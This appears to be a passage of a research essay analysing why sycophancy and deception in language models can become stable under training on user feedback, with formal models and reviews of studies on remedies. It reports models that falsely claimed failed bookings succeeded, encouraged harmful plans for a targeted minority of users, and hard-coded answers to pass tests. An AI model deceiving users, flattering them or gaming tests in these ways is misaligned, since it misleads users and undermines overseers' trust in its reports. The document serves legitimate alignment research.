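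The best-fitting scores are found by weighting each pair by how often the policy produces it, just as the best-fitting model in the theory is found by weighting each action by how often the agent takes it. A change in the policy can therefore change the scores even if no rater changes their mind. This dependence could create a trap, but Shapira and colleagues' example covers only one round and doesn't show that retraining would produce two steady states.

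It is less clear how often real reward models confuse agreement with correctness. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that they do so systematically. It claims that a choice between two answers leaves out much of what raters care about, that the reward model learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and that no amount of preference data can fix this. The paper offers no new measurements to support this argument, and its conclusion seems too strong. If raters prefer a correct answer to an agreeable one when they see both, enough such pairs should teach a flexible reward model to do the same. If they prefer the agreeable one, a reward model that favours agreement has learned their preferences accurately, and the feedback is biased.

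Shapira and colleagues lean towards biased feedback as the explanation. They suggest that raters may favour answers that feel supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Because of the second possibility, they conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. To separate bias from misreading, researchers could collect human ratings of mixed pairs and check whether the reward model ranks them as people do.

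### What training has produced so far

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested training on user ratings before the best-known public failure of this kind. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that showed almost no problematic behaviour in most of their tasks. In each round, the latest version talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained it on those ratings.

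Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, users wanted support for plans such as drug use or violence and rewarded the model for giving it. In another, the model's attempts to book a ticket failed, and users tended to react badly if it mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. Replacing up to 75 per cent of the training data with general safety data helped little.

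In these tasks the feedback favoured the misaligned action, and the model learned it despite starting out well-behaved. This fits the policy-gradient argument, but it doesn't refute the theory of Xu and colleagues. In their model, an honest steady state requires honest answers to win approval at least half the time. Users who punish any mention of a failed booking approve honest answers less often than that, so both accounts predict that honesty will disappear.

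Williams and colleagues also tested a case that bears more directly on misspecification, in which only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to recognise the small group from background information about each user, and it behaved harmfully only towards them. A learner that used one estimate for everyone would have followed the majority. This model learned to tell the groups apart because doing so earned more reward, which suggests that training doesn't limit language models to very coarse accounts of their users. But what it learned in one task often carried over to others, so it didn't treat each situation separately.

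Repeating the training with several Gemma-2 models, of up to 27 billion parameters, also increased problematic behaviour. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular model. But all these models had safety training, so the comparison can't show what would happen if one model started out manipulative and another honest.

About five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

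OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May adds that OpenAI had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It presented this as an early assessment and published no data separating the effects of the changes.

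On this account, the behaviour changed because the reward changed, which doesn't require a trap. Small-scale tests before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, as we would expect if agreement won more approval. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

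The quick recovery isn't evidence against a trap, because OpenAI replaced the sycophantic weights with older ones. A real test would have continued training the sycophantic model with the earlier reward signals. If it had become less sycophantic, the reward would have been enough to explain the behaviour. If it had stayed the same despite plenty of honest answers and a weak penalty, its starting point would have mattered.

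Shapira and colleagues measured how often a learned reward is higher for agreeing with a user than for correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had language models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, agreeing responses scored higher on average than correcting ones.

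Next, Shapira and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best of several responses from a different language model. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of this language model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version it started from. They show these changes only in charts, and they caution that reward models may have responded partly to style, because different instructions produced the two sets of responses. The largest reward model they used had about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the larger ones companies use.

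Here, training from the same starting model changed its behaviour in whichever direction the reward favoured. That supports the simpler explanation that sycophancy grows where the reward favours it. How much it grows still depends on the starting model. In their theory, the increase is proportional to the model's initial probability of agreeing with a false claim times its initial probability of correcting it, the same product as in the policy gradient. Training therefore changes little if the model almost never agrees with false claims at first.

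Their theory also allows sycophancy to rise and then fall as the pressure to earn reward increases. Suppose agreeing answers always earn a reward of 1, while corrections earn 3 in one case out of twenty and otherwise nothing. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with $\beta=1$ raises sycophancy to 58 per cent, because agreeing answers earn more on average. Under the stronger pressure of $\beta=0.5$, sycophancy falls to 26 per cent, because training favours the few excellent corrections strongly enough to outweigh the poor ones. A rise in sycophancy may therefore be temporary, so it is weak evidence that training is heading for a sycophantic steady state.

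To test whether the outcome depends on the model's starting behaviour, researchers would need to vary that behaviour and hold the feedback fixed. They could prepare two copies of one model, one that agrees with mistaken users 90 per cent of the time and one that agrees 10 per cent. The first copy's odds of agreeing would be 81 times the second's. If users reward honesty more, with the approval rates used throughout, the explanations predict different changes in this ratio.

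| Training | Ratio between the two copies' odds of agreeing |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward, no penalty | Shrinks towards 1 |
| Fixed reward, with a penalty that ties each copy to its own start | Stays at 81 |
| Single-scale reward model, retrained on each copy's own answers, with the same penalty | Grows, to about 49,000 in the first round if β is 0.1 |

Showing a trap would require the copies to move further apart while users gave both the same feedback. A ratio that stayed well above 1 would not be enough, since the penalty alone can produce that.

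## How can a misaligned steady state be removed?

An agent stays in a misaligned steady state because of the feedback it gets, the data it collects and the models it can consider. Changing any of these may get it out of that state, but no single change addresses every cause of misbehaviour. The single-scale assistant whose users approve of 60 per cent of sycophantic answers and 80 per cent of honest ones is a convenient test case.

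### Changing the feedback

Rewarding honesty more does not remove sycophancy as a steady state if the assistant always agrees with users. If approval of honest answers rises from 80 to 95 per cent, for example, the assistant's data will not reflect the increase, because it never disagrees.

The change does help an assistant that hasn't settled yet. If both approval rates are above 50 per cent, the earlier random-walk calculation gives the chance of permanent sycophancy from a neutral start as

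$$x=\frac{u\,g_S}{u\,g_S+(1-u)\,g_H},\qquad u=\frac{p_S+1-p_H}{2},\quad g_S=\frac{2p_S-1}{p_S},\quad g_H=\frac{2p_H-1}{p_H}.$$

Here $u$ is the chance that the first observation counts for agreement, $g_S$ is the chance that an assistant one step into agreement never returns to zero, and $g_H$ is the same chance for an assistant one step into honesty.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Permanent sycophancy from a neutral start | From a balance of 10 for agreement |
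|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 23% | 98.7% |
| 60% | 95% | 14% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 100% | 12.5% | 98.5% |
| 55% | 80% | 13% | 88% |
| 52% | 80% | 5% | 58% |
| 51% | 80% | 3% | 35% |
| 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Even if users approved of every honest answer, one in eight neutral assistants would still become permanently sycophantic. Lowering users' approval of agreement by 8 percentage points prevents this more often, and it also gives an assistant that already leans towards agreement a fair chance of escape.

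Xu and colleagues' model only partly supports their claim that safety is a discrete phase and does not vary continuously with the size of rewards. The sycophantic steady state disappears at a boundary, where approval of agreement is 50 per cent, but the chance of ending up in it falls smoothly to zero as approval approaches that boundary. Just above the boundary, each extra percentage point of approval adds about 3 percentage points to that chance. Designers who lowered approval to 51 per cent would have removed most of the risk for new assistants without crossing the boundary.

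A settled assistant does not stop being sycophantic as soon as approval falls below 50 per cent. After 1,000 sycophantic answers at 60 per cent approval, approvals outnumber disapprovals by around 200. If approval then dropped to 49 per cent, the assistant would give another 10,000 sycophantic answers on average before that balance reached zero. At 45 per cent it would give 2,000.

There is no boundary for a model trained by policy gradient with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. In the earlier example, a model that started at 90 per cent sycophancy ended at 55 per cent (with $\beta=0.1$). Lowering approval of agreement to 52 per cent would reduce that final figure to 35 per cent, and raising approval of honesty to 95 per cent would reduce it to 21 per cent. Raising approval of honesty is therefore the better change here, although it hardly affects an assistant in a trap,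 so designers need to know which kind of learner they have before they decide what to reward.

Designers can adjust the reward, though they usually can't make people enjoy being corrected. Suppose a fact-checker cancels the approval of some sycophantic answers. If it catches more than one in six, the effective approval rate for agreement falls from 60 per cent to below 50, and the trap disappears. The checker could also wrongly cancel the approval of up to three in eight honest answers before the approval rate for honesty fell to 50 per cent.

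A checker also helps where users prefer agreement. If users approve of 80 per cent of sycophantic answers and 60 per cent of honest ones, the checker has to catch more than three in eight sycophantic answers to make honesty the single-scale assistant's only steady state. For a policy-gradient learner without a penalty, catching more than one in four is enough. But somebody has to recognise sycophancy reliably, which is hardest when the raters share the user's mistake.

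Xu and colleagues consider this approach brittle, because a new context could move the approval rates back out of the safe region. The objection is fair for an agent that keeps learning from its users. It is weaker for a model whose weights stay fixed after training, although such a model may still adapt to feedback within a conversation.

### Supplying the missing data

Designers can show the assistant how users react to the answers it never gives, without trying to change those reactions. They could have people or another system write honest answers, collect users' ratings of them, and add both the answers and the ratings to the assistant's data.

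An assistant that has merely failed to try honesty needs little of this. The unlucky assistant from earlier gave up honesty when its weight on the true model fell to 39 per cent. One approved honest answer would bring the weight back to 60 per cent and make the assistant honest again. It would still have a 43 per cent chance of giving up honesty a second time, but five more approvals would cut that to 0.6 per cent.

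Misreading takes more honest answers to correct. Each one lowers the single-scale assistant's balance by 0.6 on average, so undoing a balance of 200 takes about 333. Random answers would take three times as many, because half of them would be sycophantic and push the balance back up. The number of honest answers needed also grows with the number of sycophantic answers the assistant has already given. After 10,000 sycophantic answers, it would need over 3,000 honest ones.

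Once the balance is well below zero, the designers can stop, because the assistant's own honest answers keep it there.

The outcome still depends on the ratings. If users approve of 80 per cent of sycophantic answers and 60 per cent of honest ones, 1,000 sycophantic answers produce a balance of about 600, and each honest answer lowers it by only 0.2. The assistant would need 3,000 honest examples to cancel the balance. A learner that interpreted the same examples correctly would learn to agree with users, because they approve of agreement more often.

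### Giving the agent a richer model class

An assistant avoids the misaligned steady state if it estimates the two approval rates separately and has enough data on both answers. However, it also loses the protection that the wrong model accidentally gives.

Suppose an assistant learns about each topic separately. Users prefer honesty by 80 per cent to 60 on a share $w$ of topics, and agreement by the same margin on the rest. With the richer model class, the assistant becomes honest on a share $w$ of topics. With the single scale and a neutral start, it has a 77 per cent chance of becoming honest on each topic where users prefer honesty and a 23 per cent chance on each of the others, so on average it becomes honest on a share $0.23+0.54w$.

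The richer class is therefore better if users prefer honesty on more than half the topics, and worse otherwise. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their questions. If $w$ were 65 per cent, the richer class would raise honesty modestly, from 58 to 65 per cent of topics. The remaining 35 per cent would need different feedback.

A finer search through the same models doesn't make the class richer. Zhu and Han propose an algorithm that discards implausible candidate models and adds more candidates in the promising regions. It helps an agent find the best-fitting model in the family it was given. For the single-scale assistant that always agrees, this would mean learning more precisely that $\theta^*$ is 0.6, which is the belief that keeps it sycophantic. (An agent that compares its whole model class with a rival faces a different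 problem, as Ba's work showed.)

### Restricting what the agent can believe

Xu and colleagues prefer to narrow the model class so that no belief the agent can hold would justify a misaligned action. They call this *subjective model engineering* and contrast it with reward engineering. Their example is the pessimistic agent in the deception model, which can't believe the risk of detection is low enough to make deception worthwhile.

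The equivalent change in the sycophancy model is to restrict the assistant to values of $\theta$ below 0.5. It would then expect honesty to win more approval whatever it observed. The table compares this change with the others for a single-scale assistant that has already given 1,000 sycophantic answers.

| Change | Users prefer honesty, 80% to 60% | Users prefer agreement, 80% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
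| Raise approval of honesty to 95% | Stays sycophantic | Stays sycophantic |
| Cancel approval of 40% of sycophantic answers | Honest after about 700 more answers | Honest after about 15,000 more answers |
| Add 400 rated honest answers | Honest almost at once | Stays sycophantic |
| Add the same 400 and estimate the rates separately | Honest at once | Stays sycophantic |
| Rule out every $\theta$ of 0.5 or more | Honest at once | Honest at once |

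The restriction in the last row appears to work best, but it works by making feedback irrelevant. An assistant with this restriction behaves exactly like one with a fixed rule to always correct the user. That is fine if the user really is mistaken, but if the assistant has misjudged who is wrong, it will not learn to stop, however much disapproval it receives.

The proposal turns Xu and colleagues' condition for guaranteed safety into a formal definition, which requires that no Berk-Nash rationalizable action is unsafe:

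$$A^{\infty}_{\mathrm{BNR}}\cap A_{\mathrm{unsafe}}=\emptyset.$$

Xu and colleagues present this as stricter than an earlier proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which would verify a system against a model of the world and a safety specification. They object that the world model may be wrong, and that a system that passes verification once may later learn to behave badly.

Both objections are reasonable, but their own definition has a similar weakness. Which actions are rationalizable depends on the data each action would produce, so checking the definition in the sycophancy model requires the true values of $p_S$ and $p_H$. For a language model, it would require knowing what the model can believe as well. The definition also covers only the long run, so the settled assistant whose approval for agreement drops to 45 per cent counts as safe, although it will give about 2,000 more sycophantic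 answers.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids the first difficulty, because it is honest whatever the true risk of detection. But its designers must know the payoffs to make it pessimistic enough. With the earlier payoffs, the lowest detection risk it considers possible must be above 45 per cent. A floor of 46 per cent fails once the gain from undetected deception rises from 100 to more than about 104. A floor of 90 per cent works up to a gain of 1,000, but no floor below 100 per cent works for every gain.

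A high floor on an agent's estimate of risk can stop it from taking useful, harmless actions. Suppose a permitted but untested way of doing a task earns 100 if it works and loses 100 if it fails, and the true chance of failure is 5 per cent. It would earn 90 on average, compared with 10 for the familiar method. An agent that can't estimate the risk of failure at less than 90 per cent will never try it. Zhu and Han similarly note that robust control can be too conservative because it plans for the worst case within a range of possibilities. Designers could apply the floor only to deceptive actions, but the agent would then need a reliable way to recognise deception. If it had one, designers could penalise or forbid deception directly.

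### Three proposals for building such an agent

Xu and colleagues suggest three ways to restrict a real system's beliefs. They didn't test any of these in trained weights, because their experiments used only system prompts.

The first is to divide the system into modules. A "risk assessor" would estimate the chance of failure, and a "policy planner" would choose what to do. The assessor's output layer would be built so that it can't report a risk below a set threshold, such as 50 per cent. But this may not limit how the planner uses the reported risk. If the planner learns from rewards, and deception usually succeeds when the assessor reports the minimum, the planner can learn to treat "50 per cent" as a sign that deception will succeed. The designers would have to prevent this.

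The second is to include many more examples of failure, ambiguity and caution in the text the model first learns from. Xu and colleagues expect this to leave negligible weight on overconfident beliefs, but any weight above zero can still grow with evidence. For example, an agent might start with odds of a million to one that the risk is 90 per cent rather than 20 per cent. If the true risk is 20 per cent, observing about 11 attempts at deception, its own or another system's, would typically be enough to make deception look worthwhile. The unsafe action also remains rationalizable, because rationalizability depends on which models the agent can consider, not on their starting weights. This method would therefore fail Xu and colleagues' own definition of safety.

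The third approach relies on interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. If researchers found the circuit that represents the probability of detection, they could remove it or clamp its value above the threshold. Xu and colleagues describe removal as a permanent guarantee. However, removing the circuit might leave the model with no estimate of the risk rather than a high one. Other parts of the network might also carry the same information, and later training could rebuild the circuit.

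### Changing what a reward means

A related idea, *inoculation prompting*, has been tested in actual training. Developers leave the faulty training examples unchanged but add an instruction that asks for the fault, then remove the instruction after training. They hope the model learns to misbehave only when told to.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen-2-7B on solutions to coding problems that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer, using prompts that requested code that would work only on that test. The model learned to cheat when trained without such a request, but cheated less and solved more problems correctly when trained with one. With two of the four requests they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training, even though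 every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the effect didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

Their sycophancy experiment is closer to the traps described here. They trained Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The user was always right, so the examples fitted a policy of confirming everything as well as they fitted a policy of confirming only correct answers. After training, the model was more likely to confirm wrong answers. Most prompts that stated during training that the user was correct reduced this effect, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the original task.

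In the theory's terms, the added sentence gives the same data another explanation. What the prompt says about this user can account for the agreement, so the data give the model less reason to agree with everyone. Inoculation thus adds a harmless explanation, unlike subjective model engineering, which would remove a harmful one.

The method depends heavily on wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly left sycophancy unchanged or made it worse. Developers also have to know about a fault before they can ask for it. Wichers and colleagues used fixed sets of examples, leaving reinforcement learning to future work, so the model's own choices never affected its data. They found that context can change what a model learns from an example, but did not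 test whether it can break a self-reinforcing loop.

One reason to worry about reward hacking is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault leads to much broader misbehaviour. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) examines this connection. According to the subtitle of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide emergent misalignment "behind contextual triggers". Inoculation could easily have this problem, since it deliberately ties the misbehaviour to a prompt. Tests with ordinary prompts could miss misbehaviour that appears when a later prompt resembles the one used in training.

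### Do these failures resist correction?

Xu and colleagues describe sycophancy and deception as structurally stable and resistant to reinforcement learning. A large test of how easily training can reduce such failures appeared in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination. (The version on Anthropic's site has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

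The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked mainly with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not use test data or answers written by a stronger model. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

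In 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy, the model learned from non-sycophantic answers that it had written itself. In one method, a sycophantic model can produce such answers by following instructions. The model answers a question, and a standard reply challenges its answer. The same model then writes two responses under different instructions, one that stands by the answer and one that gives in. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second. This supplies the missing behaviour and also changes the feedback, because developers, not users, decide which response is better.

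*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an earlier automated agent also reduced sycophancy through further training. These results suggest that such failures can be corrected without redesigning what a model can believe.

The corrections were incomplete, though. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception. They closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap on sycophancy in two comparison runs with the full set-up. The corrections also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases (sycophancy was not one of them). The check on general abilities would typically have missed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

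Training a model on its own answers can also strengthen misaligned tendencies it already has. Chen and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani in which training a model to be consistent had this effect. So when they had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they required Sonnet to address all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. After training on about 2,400 examples, the corrected model scored 65 per cent on alignment in simulated conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, so the examples don't account for the whole score.

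None of this rules out a trap, because these methods replaced the data that the model's own behaviour would have produced. The theory predicts more clearly what happens once the model goes back to learning from its users. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Suppose such a correction cuts a model's sycophancy from 90 to 10 per cent, and training on user feedback then resumes with $\beta=0.1$, each round starting from the latest version. Users approve of 80 per cent of answers that agree with them and 60 per cent of those that don't. If the reward model estimates both approval rates accurately, sycophancy returns to 45 per cent after one round and 86 per cent after two. If the reward model uses a single scale and developers retrain it on the model's latest answers, sycophancy falls to 3 per cent and then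 to 0.6 per cent, because the correction has moved the model below the threshold share. A quick relapse would therefore suggest biased feedback. If honesty lasted even though users preferred agreement, that would be much better evidence of two steady states than the correction itself can provide.
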